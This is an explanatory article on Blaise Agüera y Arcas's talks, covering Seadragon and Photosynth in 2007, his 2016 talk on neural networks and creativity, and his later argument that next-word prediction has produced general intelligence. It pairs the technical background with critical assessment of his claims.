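# Blaise Agüera y Arcas's TED talks and public lectures

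## The speaker and the 2007 demonstration of Seadragon and Photosynth

Blaise Agüera y Arcas is an American software engineer and AI researcher whose public talks cover subjects from image software to the nature of intelligence. In 2003 he founded the company that became Seadragon Software. He sold it to Microsoft in 2006 and later became the architect of Bing Maps, Microsoft's online mapping service. In December 2013 he left for Google, where he is now a vice president and the chief technology officer of its Technology & Society division. Google Research, in *Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, credits him with inventing federated learning, a way of training one AI model across many devices without sharing their users' private data. He also founded Paradigms of Intelligence, a Google group that does basic research on AI.

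His TED talks, and his talks at TEDx events, which local organisers run under licence from TED, are:

- March 2007, TED2007 in Monterey, California: *How PhotoSynth can connect the world's images*, a demonstration of image software.
- February 2010, TED2010: *Augmented-reality maps*, a demonstration of Bing Maps.
- May 2016, TED: *How computers are learning to be creative*, on the link between perceiving and creating.
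- March 2024, TEDxManchester: *What Data Tells Us About the Future of Human Identity*, on surveys about behaviour, gender and sexuality that he ran between 2016 and 2021.
- June 2025, TEDxCatawba (2025) in Hickory, North Carolina: *The Intelligence of Us: Rethinking Minds in the Age of AI*.

*Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, a biography on TEDxCatawba's website, also mentions a 2012 TED talk on Seadragon and Photosynth but does not give its title.

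Three terms recur in his later talks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can, though speakers differ on how capable it must be to qualify. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Agüera y Arcas has come to believe that AGI is already here and that fears of existential risk from AI are misplaced. In 2007 he discussed none of these topics and used his roughly six minutes to demonstrate two pieces of software, Seadragon and Photosynth.

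### Seadragon

Agüera y Arcas first demonstrated Seadragon, which Microsoft had acquired along with his company about a year earlier. He moved through many gigabytes of photographs, zooming and rearranging them without visible delay. Most came from ordinary digital cameras, but one was a scan of about 300 megapixels from the Library of Congress. He told the audience that the size made no difference, because the only thing that ought to limit such a system is the number of pixels on the screen.

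He did not explain how software can meet that standard. The usual example is an image pyramid, a stack of copies of one picture, each half as wide and half as high as the one below it. The software cuts every copy into square tiles, commonly 256 pixels on a side. When someone views the whole picture, the software fetches one of the small copies. When they zoom in, the software switches to a larger copy and fetches only the tiles inside the window.

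The extra copies take up little room. Each has a quarter of the pixels of the copy below it, so the whole stack needs

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3

of the original's storage. A picture of 20,000 by 15,000 pixels, which makes 300 megapixels, shrinks to about 157 by 118 after seven halvings and then fits on a single tile. At full size the same picture fills 4,661 tiles. A screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, showing the picture at full detail, can touch at most nine columns and six rows of them, or 54 tiles. That is a little over one per cent of the full-size copy, and the number would stay at 54 if the scan were a hundred times larger. A slow connection still makes the viewer wait, but the wait no longer grows with the picture.

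MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft's Shiny New Toy* (2008), a long account of the talk and the software behind it, quotes Agüera y Arcas describing Seadragon as "a 3-D virtual memory manager for images". With virtual memory, an operating system keeps in fast memory only the data that a program is using at that moment.

Next he brought up the complete text of Dickens's *Bleak House*, with one chapter in each column. He zoomed in until single letters filled the screen, to prove that the program held real text and not a picture of a page, but said he would not recommend reading a novel this way. An issue of *The Guardian* was a better example, since a newspaper already works at several scales. A large image marked the start of each section, and the reader zoomed in from there. His team had put an invented car advertisement in one corner of the issue, with other models and technical specifications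 in print too small to see without zooming in. He hoped that advertisements like it would put an end to pop-up windows.

### Photosynth and structure from motion

The rest of the talk was about Photosynth, which combined Seadragon with separate computer vision research. On stage, Agüera y Arcas credited that research to Noah Snavely, a graduate student at the University of Washington, and to Snavely's advisers, Steve Seitz of the university and Rick Szeliski of Microsoft Research. The part of the demonstration that drew the most applause was based on their work. Snavely had begun the research as a doctoral thesis under the name Photo Tourism. According to MIT Technology Review, Agüera y Arcas was a new employee when he walked past Snavely's presentation at an internal Microsoft workshop in spring 2006. A combined version was ready to show by that summer.

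*Photo Tourism*, the 2006 paper by Snavely, Seitz and Szeliski behind the demonstration, presented a system that uses overlapping photographs from an unordered collection to compute the viewpoint of each one and a sparse 3D model of the scene. This technique is called structure from motion. It supplies information missing from tourists' photographs, which did not record how far away things were and, in 2007, seldom recorded where the photographer stood. Snavely explained that if you close one eye and move your head from side to side, near things shift more than distant ones, and the difference shows how far away they are. Photo Tourism makes the same kind of comparison between photographs taken by many people from different places.

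The software starts by finding distinctive points in every photograph, such as the corner of a carved arch or an oddly shaped paving stone. It then compares photographs to find points that appear in more than one of them. Last, it estimates the cameras and the 3D points together. It starts from rough positions, calculates where each 3D point would appear in each photograph, and measures how far that falls from where the point actually appears. This distance is the reprojection error. The software keeps adjusting the cameras and the points to make the total as small as possible. In its standard form the total is

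E = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼ ‖ qᵢⱼ − P(Cᵢ, Xⱼ) ‖²

where Cᵢ stands for the position, direction and focal length of camera i, and Xⱼ for the location of point j in space. P(Cᵢ, Xⱼ) is the spot in photograph i where point j ought to appear, and qᵢⱼ is the spot where the software found it. The factor vᵢⱼ is 1 if the point appears in that photograph and 0 if it does not.

A count of the unknowns shows why matched points are enough to recover all of this. Each point has three unknown coordinates. Each camera has seven unknowns, three for its position, three for its direction and one for its focal length. A point that appears in two photographs supplies four measurements, two from each picture, and adds only three unknowns, so one measurement is left over to help locate the cameras. Two cameras have fourteen unknowns. Seven of these describe where the whole scene lies, which way it faces and how big it is, and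 the photographs cannot determine them, however many there are. Seven matched points are therefore enough, in principle, to determine the other seven. In practice the software needs many more, because some of the matches are wrong.

Photographs alone leave seven unknowns, which matter for what came later in the talk. The method cannot distinguish a cathedral from a perfect scale model or place either one on a map, so someone has to supply the location and size.

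Agüera y Arcas showed the method first on pictures of Grassi Lakes in the Canadian Rockies and then on pictures of Notre Dame in Paris. The second model came from an early prototype, and he joked that the examples on the public website were tamer because his team had to worry about lawyers. The cathedral pictures came from a search for "Notre Dame" on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Such a search also returned men in T-shirts and views of a university campus. In a later download of almost 12,000 pictures under the same name, about half had no geometric relation to the rest. Such pictures drop out at the matching stage because they share no points with the building.

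Hundreds of photographs remained in the model on stage. *Modeling the World from Internet Photo Collections* (Snavely, Seitz and Szeliski, 2007) describes a method built for that scale. Each photograph appeared as an orange cone floating in space, which marked where the system estimated the photographer had stood, as Zuckerman explained in *Seadragon, Photosynth*, a blog post from the conference. The cameras ranged from mobile phones to professional models, and in many of the pictures somebody's face blocked part of the view. One picture showed a poster of the cathedral, and the software had lined it up correctly with the real façade, which got a good reaction. This worked because the software compares local patterns, and a printed arch has much the same patterns as a stone one.

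### The claim about linked photographs

Agüera y Arcas drew the talk's one general idea from the Notre Dame model. He said that when everybody's photographs are linked, they make something "greater than the sum of the parts".

This is literally true of the geometry, because no single snapshot of Notre Dame contains the building's depth. The software can recover it only from the overlap between snapshots. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point to MIT Technology Review, saying that with more and more visual data, "the quantity becomes quality".

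Agüera y Arcas also saw a social use for Photosynth. If one visitor names all the saints on a cathedral façade, the software can add those names to everyone else's photographs of the same statues. Each new contributor makes the collection more useful to the others, which he called a classic network effect. He expected this process to produce a model of the entire Earth, built from aerial and satellite pictures and from what he called the "collective memory".

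Chris Anderson, the head of TED, then asked Agüera y Arcas to confirm that all the pictures shared anywhere in the world would link together within the next few years. Agüera y Arcas said yes, and said the software discovered hyperlinks between images based on their content.

That answer went well beyond what the method could do. The method can link two photographs only if they show some of the same surface. Visitors photograph a famous cathedral from every side, but a portrait against a plain wall or a photograph of an ordinary back garden may match nothing. The search for matches also grows quickly, since comparing every photograph with every other takes about 500,000 comparisons for a thousand photographs and about 500 billion for a million.

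Researchers made progress on scale. One shortcut was to reconstruct a small "skeletal set" of important photographs first and then attach the others in a much faster step, according to course slides from the University of Washington (2011). A model of Trafalgar Square in London started with a skeleton of 277 photographs and ended with 2,973. The group later adapted the method to entire cities and began a project called Rome in a Day, according to the University of Washington page for Photo Tourism. Each model still showed a heavily photographed place and was built from its own collection of pictures.

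### What became of Photosynth

The first reactions were enthusiastic. Zuckerman thought the Notre Dame model was perhaps the most amazing demonstration he had seen that year. In *Picture this*, a blog post at the London School of Economics, Beckett (2007) was more interested in the idea of collective memory than in the pictures, and wondered whether journalists could assemble a story from millions of people's accounts in the same way. The recording later received more than 5.8 million views.

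A year after the talk, MIT Technology Review was more skeptical. Microsoft still offered only an online demonstration, and the magazine judged Photosynth to be "mostly promise with little proof". It doubted that users would pay for the software as it stood, and thought its future would depend on whether a community formed around it and found its own uses for it. Gary Flake, who ran the Microsoft laboratory behind Photosynth, said the team had thought of dozens of applications. One of the most likely was to combine Photosynth with Microsoft's online maps.

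Agüera y Arcas showed that combination at TED in 2010. In *Augmented-reality maps*, he moved from an aerial view of a city down to street level, where software had fitted Flickr photographs into Microsoft's panoramas, and then inside Pike Place Market in Seattle. Colleagues there sent live video over a 4G network, and the map software laid it over the stored images. The result was a little chaotic because the camera operator kept pointing the wrong way.

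In TED's *An app that lets you swoop through 3D space* (2013), Agüera y Arcas described the faults of the original Photosynth. He said it treated each photograph as a flat poster hanging in space, which worked well for a close-up of a painting but less well for real three-dimensional places. Because people could take pictures from anywhere, the results were "tangled spiderwebs" in which it was hard to know where to go next. Shooting enough pictures also took a long time. For the new version, which Microsoft released that December, the photographer moved in one of a few set ways, such as walking forward, circling an object or sliding past a wall. A dozen to a hundred or so pictures then produced a smooth path through the scene.

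The new version produced better results by giving up much of the 2007 idea. It relied on pictures one person took for the purpose, whereas the Notre Dame model had used pictures strangers had taken for their own reasons. Agüera y Arcas had expected the separate scenes to be linked within a few years of 2007, but his team still hoped to do this "down the road", as TED put it. He left for Google the same month, and Microsoft closed the service in February 2017.

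Structure from motion has long outlasted Photosynth. Gaussian splatting, a 2023 technique that draws a scene as a great many soft coloured blobs, usually starts from the camera positions and 3D points that structure from motion provides. Neural networks have begun to take over that first step. VGGT, which researchers at Oxford and Meta released in 2025, estimates the camera positions and 3D points for a whole set of photographs in a single pass, without the long round of adjustments that Snavely's software needed.

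## The 2016 talk on perception and creativity

Photosynth could match an arch in one photograph with the same arch in another, but it could not recognise it as an arch. By 2016 neural networks could do that, and Agüera y Arcas led a team at Google whose networks let people search their own photographs by content. He spoke about this work in May 2016 at TED@BCG Paris, an event held by TED and the Boston Consulting Group. The recording came out on 28 June, according to TheTVDB's *How Computers Are Learning To Be Creative*.

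In *How computers are learning to be creative*, Agüera y Arcas described perception as turning sounds and images into concepts, and creativity as the reverse, turning a concept into something in the world. He illustrated the link with a line usually attributed to Michelangelo, that every block of stone has a statue inside it and the sculptor's job is to discover it. He took this to mean that people create by perceiving.

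### From nerve cells to a formula

He then gave a short history of brain science. In the 19th century the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal used stains that picked out single nerve cells, and he drew their long branches, which look rather like wires. By the Second World War researchers could run electrical experiments on live neurons. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts looked at one of Cajal's drawings of the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, and read it as a circuit diagram. Agüera y Arcas said they had many details wrong, but he thought they were right about the basic idea that the visual cortex works as a series of computing elements that pass information from one to the next.

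An artificial network for recognising birds has the same layout. The pixels form the first layer, and each layer passes numbers to the next through connections of different strengths, which are the network's weights. At the far end, a unit that stands for "bird" responds. He reduced all of this to one line:

x "×" w = y

Here x stands for the pixels, perhaps a million of them, w for the weights and y for the label. He put the multiplication sign in quotation marks because the real operation is a long series of complicated calculations. But the equation still has only three quantities, so anyone who knows two can try to solve for the third. Solving for y is perception, solving for w is learning, and solving for x produces an image.

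Perception is the easy case because the input (x) and the network's weights (w) are both known, so multiplying them gives the answer, just as 2 times 3 gives 6. Agüera y Arcas showed a phone running such a network, which identified the species in a series of bird pictures.

Learning, which means finding w, is harder. If x is 2 and y is 6, division gives w = 3, but the operation in a real network has no inverse, so the computer has to guess w, measure the error and guess again. In Agüera y Arcas's example, the error was 6 at w = 0 and 4 at w = 1, and after about a dozen steps w had reached 2.999.

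He did not say how the computer chooses its next guess. The usual method is gradient descent, which works out how the error changes as w changes and then moves w a little way downhill. His error was the plain difference, 6 − 2w, which drops below zero once w passes 3 and so has no lowest point at the right answer. Squaring it fixes that. The slope of (6 − 2w)² is −4(6 − 2w), and with a step size of 1/16 each new guess is

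w + (6 − 2w)/4

which halves the remaining gap every time. The same method finds x when w is fixed at 3. The error is then (6 − 3x)², and with a step size of 1/36 each new guess is x + (6 − 3x)/6.

| Step | Learning: w, when x = 2 and y = 6 | Generating: x, when w = 3 and y = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 1.75 |
| 12 | 2.9993 | 1.9995 |

In a real network, the software calculates the slopes by working backwards through the layers from the error at the output. During training, it uses them to adjust the weights over many labelled examples. To make a picture, it freezes the weights, carries the calculation back to the pixels and adjusts those instead. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on image synthesis, calls this procedure model inversion.

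Agüera y Arcas told the audience that people learn in "exactly the same way", since adults tell babies which things are birds and which are not. This overstates the similarity, because children learn to see mostly without anyone labelling things for them, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains calculate anything like these slopes.

### Why a label does not determine a picture

The equation 3x = 6 has one solution, but an enormous number of pictures fit the same label. Suppose an image has just two pixels and the network computes 3x₁ + 3x₂. Any two pixel values that add up to 2 now give the right output, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and absurd answers like (100, −98). Gradient descent changes both pixels equally, so the result depends on the starting picture. It arrives at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0) and at (2, 0) if it starts from (3, 1).

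Recognition networks can easily be made to give absurd answers. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that such networks would score highly. They found pictures that no person could recognise, some resembling television static, which the networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

Google's engineers had the same problem. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the company's first public account of the work, describes starting from random noise and adjusting it towards "banana". This did not work very well until they also required the picture to have the statistics of natural images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

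Agüera y Arcas used his own face to show that a network's output can leave the corresponding image ambiguous. A network that tells faces apart has to ignore pose and lighting, because these vary between pictures of the same person. When his team set the output, y, to his face and solved for the image, x, nothing in y specified a pose, so the picture showed him from several viewpoints at once. He called it "kind of cubist". Using a photograph of a face as a guide made the picture more coherent, though he admitted it was not perfect.

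*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a copy of the program that Google released in 2015, includes one way to use a guide image, which supplies some of the information that the label lacks. The software runs the guide through the network and records how the units in one layer respond. It then adjusts the new picture until the picture's responses in that layer line up with the closest matches from the guide.

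### DeepDream and the poetry camera

The experiments began with Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer in Google's Zurich office whose official job was to keep spam and pornography out of search results. According to Miller's *DeepDream*, an extract from a book on AI and art, Mordvintsev woke in the night on 18 May 2015, thought he had heard an intruder, found the door locked, and sat down to write the code. He tried it on the cat from a picture of a cat and a beagle. The altered cat had extra eyes on its head and haunches, and doglike features all over because the training images included 118 breeds of dog.

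In Mordvintsev's program, which became known as DeepDream, the user supplies a picture and picks a layer of the network, instead of solving for x with a chosen label. The software then changes the picture to strengthen the layer's existing responses. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first change makes it look more like one, the bird units respond more strongly, and the next change increases the resemblance further. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that lower layers produced strokes and simple ornament, while higher layers produced whole objects. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas.

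The released program does this at four sizes, like the copies in an image pyramid. It starts with a copy about 36 per cent as wide as the original, makes ten changes, enlarges the added detail by a factor of 1.4 and repeats the process at the next size. Before each change, it shifts the picture by a random amount of up to 32 pixels. The notebook describes the use of several sizes and the random shifts as simple tricks for getting good images.

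Two of the works that Agüera y Arcas showed started from chosen labels. In *Animal Parade*, Mike Tyka, an engineer in his group, changed the label, y, from one animal to another, and the picture changed shape to match. Tyka and Mordvintsev also reduced all the labels to two dimensions and generated an image for every point, which made a map of everything the network could recognise. Later in the talk, Agüera y Arcas showed what the software did to an ordinary photograph of clouds. In a further experiment, Tyka repeatedly let the software alter the cloud image and zoomed in on the result, and after a few frames none of the film's imagery came from the original photograph.

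Agüera y Arcas described this loop as the network asking, "What do I think I see next?" "Next" meant only the next enlarged frame. This was the closest he came to talking about prediction in 2016, and he did not present perception or creativity as prediction. That thesis came later, and in his book *What is Intelligence?* (2025) he wrote that a next-word predictor had seemingly turned out to be "a real AI".

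His last example came from the artist Ross Goodwin, who carried a camera connected to a computer in his backpack. The computer wrote a poem about whatever the camera photographed, and Agüera y Arcas thought the poetry "kind of not bad, actually". According to Nautilus' *Best Screenplay Goes to the Algorithms* (2019), the computer's poem about a Dürer engraving of Saint Jerome in his study began "A Stone Wall fills a sea, A shadow of rivers".

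Goodwin's poetry camera first produced short descriptions of the picture, such as "blue sky with clouds". A program that had learned from 20th-century poems to predict the next character then continued each description. The camera both perceived and generated, but it did not run a recogniser in reverse, so it does not support the idea that one network can do both.

### The argument from perceiving to creating

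Agüera y Arcas demonstrated that networks his team had trained only to recognise things could also generate them when run in reverse. At the end of the talk, he concluded that "exactly the same machinery" does both jobs, and therefore that "any creature, any being, any alien" able to perceive in this way can also create.

The claim about reversal is mostly right, though "reverse" is imprecise. The software runs the network forwards on a picture, works out which pixel changes would raise the score, makes them and runs it forwards again. This search and the constraint that keeps the picture looking natural are both additions to the network. Without such help, the method tends to fail. On ordinary classifiers it leads to "imperceptible and meaningless modifications", according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022).

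Later work suggests that the added help can be quite small. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), MIT researchers trained a classifier to resist small changes designed to fool it. They could then generate pictures, fill in missing parts and sharpen blurred images just by raising the classifier's scores. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), Fort and Whitaker generated pictures without special training. They used CLIP, a family of networks that match pictures with text, and built each picture as a sum of versions at many sizes, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224. With some random shifts and noise added, this produced recognisable volcanoes and views of Cambridge in winter. When they adjusted the pixels directly, using the same kind of network, they got patterns that looked like noise.

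This is the best evidence for the first part of his argument. A rule about combining sizes contains no information about volcanoes, so the knowledge of what one looks like must have come from CLIP. But Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP models made particularly bad generators, for no obvious reason, so a network can evidently be good at recognising things but poor at producing them.

That makes the extension to "any being" doubtful. The same weights serve for recognising and creating, but creating also requires a search, and an animal could have the weights without the search. A bee that can recognise a flower may not be able to imagine or make one. Agüera y Arcas could answer that recognition is the hard part and that a search is easy to add. In another talk he pointed out that the early layers of artificial networks learn patterns "essentially the same" as those that neurons respond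 to in the visual cortex of real animals. That is a reason to think that brains and networks recognise things in similar ways, but not that every brain can also search for a picture.

People also made most of the creative decisions. In *DeepDream* (2015), the post that released the code, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka wrote that users could supply an image and choose the layers, the number of rounds and the amount of zoom. People had picked the training pictures, which is why so many dogs appeared in the results, and they decided which results were worth showing.

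Agüera y Arcas responded to this kind of objection in his essay *Art in the Age of Machine Intelligence*. Photographers already work with millions of lines of code, written by engineers whose taste affects every picture, so he concluded that "Photographers are cyborgs". He thought critics tend to change the criteria for art whenever a new technology meets them, as they did with early photography. He was modest about the results so far, comparing them to daguerreotypes, the first commercially successful photographs.

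The reply is a good defence of art made with neural networks, but it supports the talk's conclusion less well. If the artist is a person and a machine together, the network has not been shown to create anything alone.

The philosopher Margaret Boden held that a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable. DeepDream did well on the first two, producing creatures that Google's engineers labelled "Pig-Snail" and "Camel-Bird". But its only measure of value was how strongly a layer of its neural network responded. This would not trouble the computer scientist Pablo Gervás, whom Nautilus quotes as saying of machine poetry, "The magic doesn't come from the writer, it comes from the reader". However, people also value sunsets and driftwood without crediting anyone with creativity.

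Agüera y Arcas began the talk by defining creativity as turning a concept into something in the world. The networks clearly meet this definition, but so does a program that looks up the word "bird" and displays a stored photograph. He did not want to count such a program, so his definition needs some requirement of novelty, and probably one of value too. In another talk, he stressed that the network was not pasting together pictures from a database. It had only a few million weights and took up about as much space as one photograph from a phone. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls the images collages, as TED's own description of the 2016 talk did.

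### Image generators after 2016

DeepDream led to an exhibition in San Francisco and to research into what individual parts of a network respond to. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released a software library for that research that built on DeepDream. The main progress in image generation came from networks trained from the start to generate images. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve through the competition.

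Diffusion models then overtook GANs. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, described how they work. During training, the software adds random noise to a picture and the network estimates what was added. Training reduces the squared error

‖ε(xₜ, t) − ε‖²

where xₜ is the noisy picture, t the noise level, ε the noise actually added and ε(xₜ, t) the network's estimate of it. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. In terms of the 2016 formula this is still solving for w, but the task during training is now to repair pictures instead of naming them.

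Dhariwal and Nichol got better pictures from a diffusion model by adding an image classifier, a method they called classifier guidance. At each step, the classifier works out which pixel changes would make the chosen label more probable, and the software shifts the picture that way. This is very close to what Agüera y Arcas showed in 2016, except that the diffusion model keeps the picture looking natural.

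The separate recogniser soon became unnecessary. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worried that steering by a classifier might raise test scores merely by fooling classifiers. They trained a single network to estimate the noise both with and without the label, and then exaggerated the difference between its two estimates:

(1 + s) ε(x, y) − s ε(x)

A larger s ties the picture more closely to the label y and makes the results less varied. *Generative Models* (2026) reports that the method gives significantly better images than classifier guidance, because a classifier can label a picture correctly without using most of it. A generator has to account for the whole picture, which helps explain why recognisers need so much help to produce a convincing image.

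Ho and Salimans based their formula on the idea that a generator contains a classifier. If a model estimates how probable a picture is given a label and how probable it is in general, the ratio shows, by Bayes' rule, how well the label fits. They warned that a classifier obtained this way would not necessarily be good.

By 2026 image generators could produce complex, detailed scenes from precise instructions, and there was much stronger evidence that they can also perceive. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, a small amount of extra training in vision tasks. The model answers with pictures, so when asked to mark the skateboards in a photograph, for instance, it colours them pure yellow.

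On a test of labelling every pixel in street scenes, it scored 69.9 against 65.2 for SAM 3, a specialist system, when neither had trained on the test's data. A system that had trained on that data scored far higher, at 84.2. It was also slightly better than the best specialist at judging distances, scoring 0.929 against 0.918, and remained about as good at making pictures as before.

These results support the idea that perceiving and generating can share most of their machinery. However, Gabeur and colleagues started with a system that could create and found that it could perceive, which is the reverse of Agüera y Arcas's claim that whatever can perceive can create. The best evidence for his claim still comes from experiments like those of Fort and Whitaker, in which people supply the search and the constraints.

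## Lectures and interviews on prediction and general intelligence, 2019 to 2026

In 2015, the year before the Paris talk, Agüera y Arcas's team at Google also began work on Gboard, a keyboard for Android phones that suggested the next word as a person typed. He now regards predicting the next word, on a vastly larger scale, as a route to general intelligence. In a 2026 interview, he told MIT's Poggio Lab that in 2015 he saw no such route and knew nobody who did.

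### How next-word prediction works

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It gives every word in its vocabulary a probability,

P(next word | previous words)

where the bar means "given". One of the examples in the introduction to *What is Intelligence?*, which Antikythera published online, is "When the cat knocked over my water glass, the keyboard got". A crude model that uses only the last two words might give "stuck" a probability of 0.5 and "wet" 0.1. A model that uses the whole sentence might give "wet" 0.8.

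To write more than one word, the software adds the chosen word to the text and runs the model again. If "and" then has a probability of 0.5, and "stopped" after that has 0.4, the probability of continuing with "wet and stopped" is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

With enough repetitions the model writes a paragraph or an essay.

Training uses existing text. The penalty for each guess is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If that word was "wet", the crude model's penalty is 2.30 and the better model's is 0.22. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, as it did for the bird recogniser. But nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the next word, so training can use much of the internet.

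Some missing words are easy to predict, such as the one after "Humpty". Others take knowledge and arithmetic, such as the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies (about 3.9 million). A good prediction of what friends decide to do for a woman who has stayed indoors since her dog died depends on what they think she is feeling. Researchers concluded that a really good next-word predictor would need general intelligence, so they expected prediction to always be mediocre. Larger models did better, but Agüera y Arcas thought that hoping for reasoning from size alone was like hoping to reach the moon by climbing a tall tree.

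### From the NeurIPS keynote to LaMDA

In December 2019, Agüera y Arcas gave a keynote titled *Social Intelligence* at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in Vancouver. He wrote in the abstract that neural networks could outperform people at almost any task with a clear measure of error and enough data, but that this had "not created anything resembling a 'who'". The abstract does not mention larger language models and suggests instead that general intelligence might come from evolution, populations of learners and the accumulation of culture.

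Google announced a chatbot called Meena the next month. It was a next-word predictor much like the one in the keyboard, but far bigger. Agüera y Arcas later called it his first real inkling that he had been wrong. LaMDA followed in 2021, with up to 137 billion weights compared with Meena's 2.6 billion, and he stayed up late many nights talking to it.

In one early conversation, Agüera y Arcas asked LaMDA whether it was a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no inner experience. It answered that it had feelings and that he would "just have to take my word for it". He accepted in his essay *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022) that the answer proved nothing.

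Other exchanges were better tests. He told LaMDA a story in which Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and Bob secretly moves them under a sofa cushion. When he asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA answered the drawer, which requires keeping her beliefs separate from the facts. He also wrote that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA correctly took "it" to mean the bottle. When he wrote that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball instead, LaMDA took "it" to mean the violin.

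He told the Poggio Lab that Meena and LaMDA could also write a short working program that was not in their training data, explain a joke and apply a term he had just defined. He thought general intelligence would then need only more scale and some "tweaking". In the abstract of a 2022 workshop talk, *A multiscale social model of intelligence*, he called the models' abilities "unexpected" for systems that were "nothing but sequence learners".

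But a few conversations are weak evidence. Psychologists have long used stories like the one about Alice to test children, so many of them are on the web. LaMDA was also more than a plain next-word predictor. Google had trained it further on a few thousand turns of dialogue that people had rated. For each reply, the software generated about twenty candidates and used the same model to rank and filter them. Google's paper, *LaMDA* (2022), reports that scale alone improved the quality of conversation but did less for safety and factual accuracy.

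### The case in the Long Now lecture

Agüera y Arcas made this argument most fully in a lecture in San Francisco on 16 September 2025 for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He began with the old distinction between "narrow" AI, such as face recognition, and AGI. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel had proposed that the two differ in kind, which he called the core AGI hypothesis. Agüera y Arcas had believed this too, and had expected neuroscience to reveal a missing trick that separated real intelligence from the narrow kind.

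His next premise was that no trick had turned up. Meena and LaMDA performed the same task as the keyboard with more weights and more text, and they could hold a conversation about almost anything. He admitted he had been snobbish about Silicon Valley's faith in scale and said "the nerds were right". He did not count the transformer, the network design behind LaMDA and most later language models, as the trick. In his view, its main advantage is that it suits training on many processors at once, and other designs would behave much the same if they were big enough.

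He then said that models had grown by a factor of about 1.25 a year since 1950, and by 3.72 a year once training on unlabelled data became widespread. At the first rate, size doubles about every three years and grows ninefold in a decade. At the second, it doubles about every six months and grows roughly 500,000-fold in a decade.

He said that growth had stayed at the higher rate ever since, which is doubtful if size means the number of weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights. Growing by a factor of 3.72 each year for five years would bring that to about 125 trillion, far more than any language model that a company is known to have released by the time of the lecture. Companies had also improved their models with better data and with further training that rewarded correct answers. The evidence is therefore stronger for his claim that there was no single missing trick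 than for the idea that scale alone explains the progress.

In a final thought experiment, he asked whether the people who coined the term AGI would have said it had arrived if someone had shown them a current model in about 2000. "Of course they would have," he said. He thought people were slow to admit it now because they had expected a trick, because steady progress never produced an obvious moment of arrival, and because nobody fully understood why scaling worked. He suspected that human insecurity also played a part. He concluded that the core AGI hypothesis was wrong.

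### Whether a bar from 2000 settles the matter

Agüera y Arcas had first made the claim in 2023 with Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they wrote that current models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its limits. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called this "an epic act of goal-post shifting" in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023).

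Some of the people in the thought experiment can still be asked for their opinion. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits Goertzel with popularising the term in 2007, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. When Marcus and Davis asked Legg about the 2023 article, they took his answer to mean that the article had lowered the standard for AGI. In November 2026, Legg still had not said that AGI had arrived. He gave a 65% chance that "minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the thinking a typical person can, would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

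We can't tell from Legg's view today what he would have said at first sight in 2000. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, accepts something close to the thought experiment. In an interview published in Chinese by 凤凰网科技 as *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), he said that many people would have called today's models AGI if they had seen them seven years earlier. But he thinks the models lack the crucial ability to keep learning from experience.

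First impressions can also be wrong about what a test measures. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Today's models are far more general than Deep Blue, so Agüera y Arcas has a much better case for calling them generally intelligent. But that case depends on what the models can do, and how an imaginary audience in 2000 would react adds little to it.

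### Disagreements about definitions and about abilities

He and his Google colleagues have fairly similar views on abilities. He told the Poggio Lab that it was "definitely not the case" that growing transformers would solve every problem, and he gave long-term memory as his example. A model's context window, the text it can use at one time, now holds about as much as *The Lord of the Rings*. Models tend to do worse as the window fills up, partly because they cannot forget instructions that no longer apply. This is a problem for using a long window as long-term memory, as researchers had hoped to do. Some models work around it by saving notes in files, as a person with a failing memory might use a notebook.

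That is close to the gap Vinyals described. Whether it rules out general intelligence depends on the definition. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. If intelligence means solving the problem at hand, Molaison was plainly intelligent and so are current models, but neither qualifies if the definition includes learning a job over several months.

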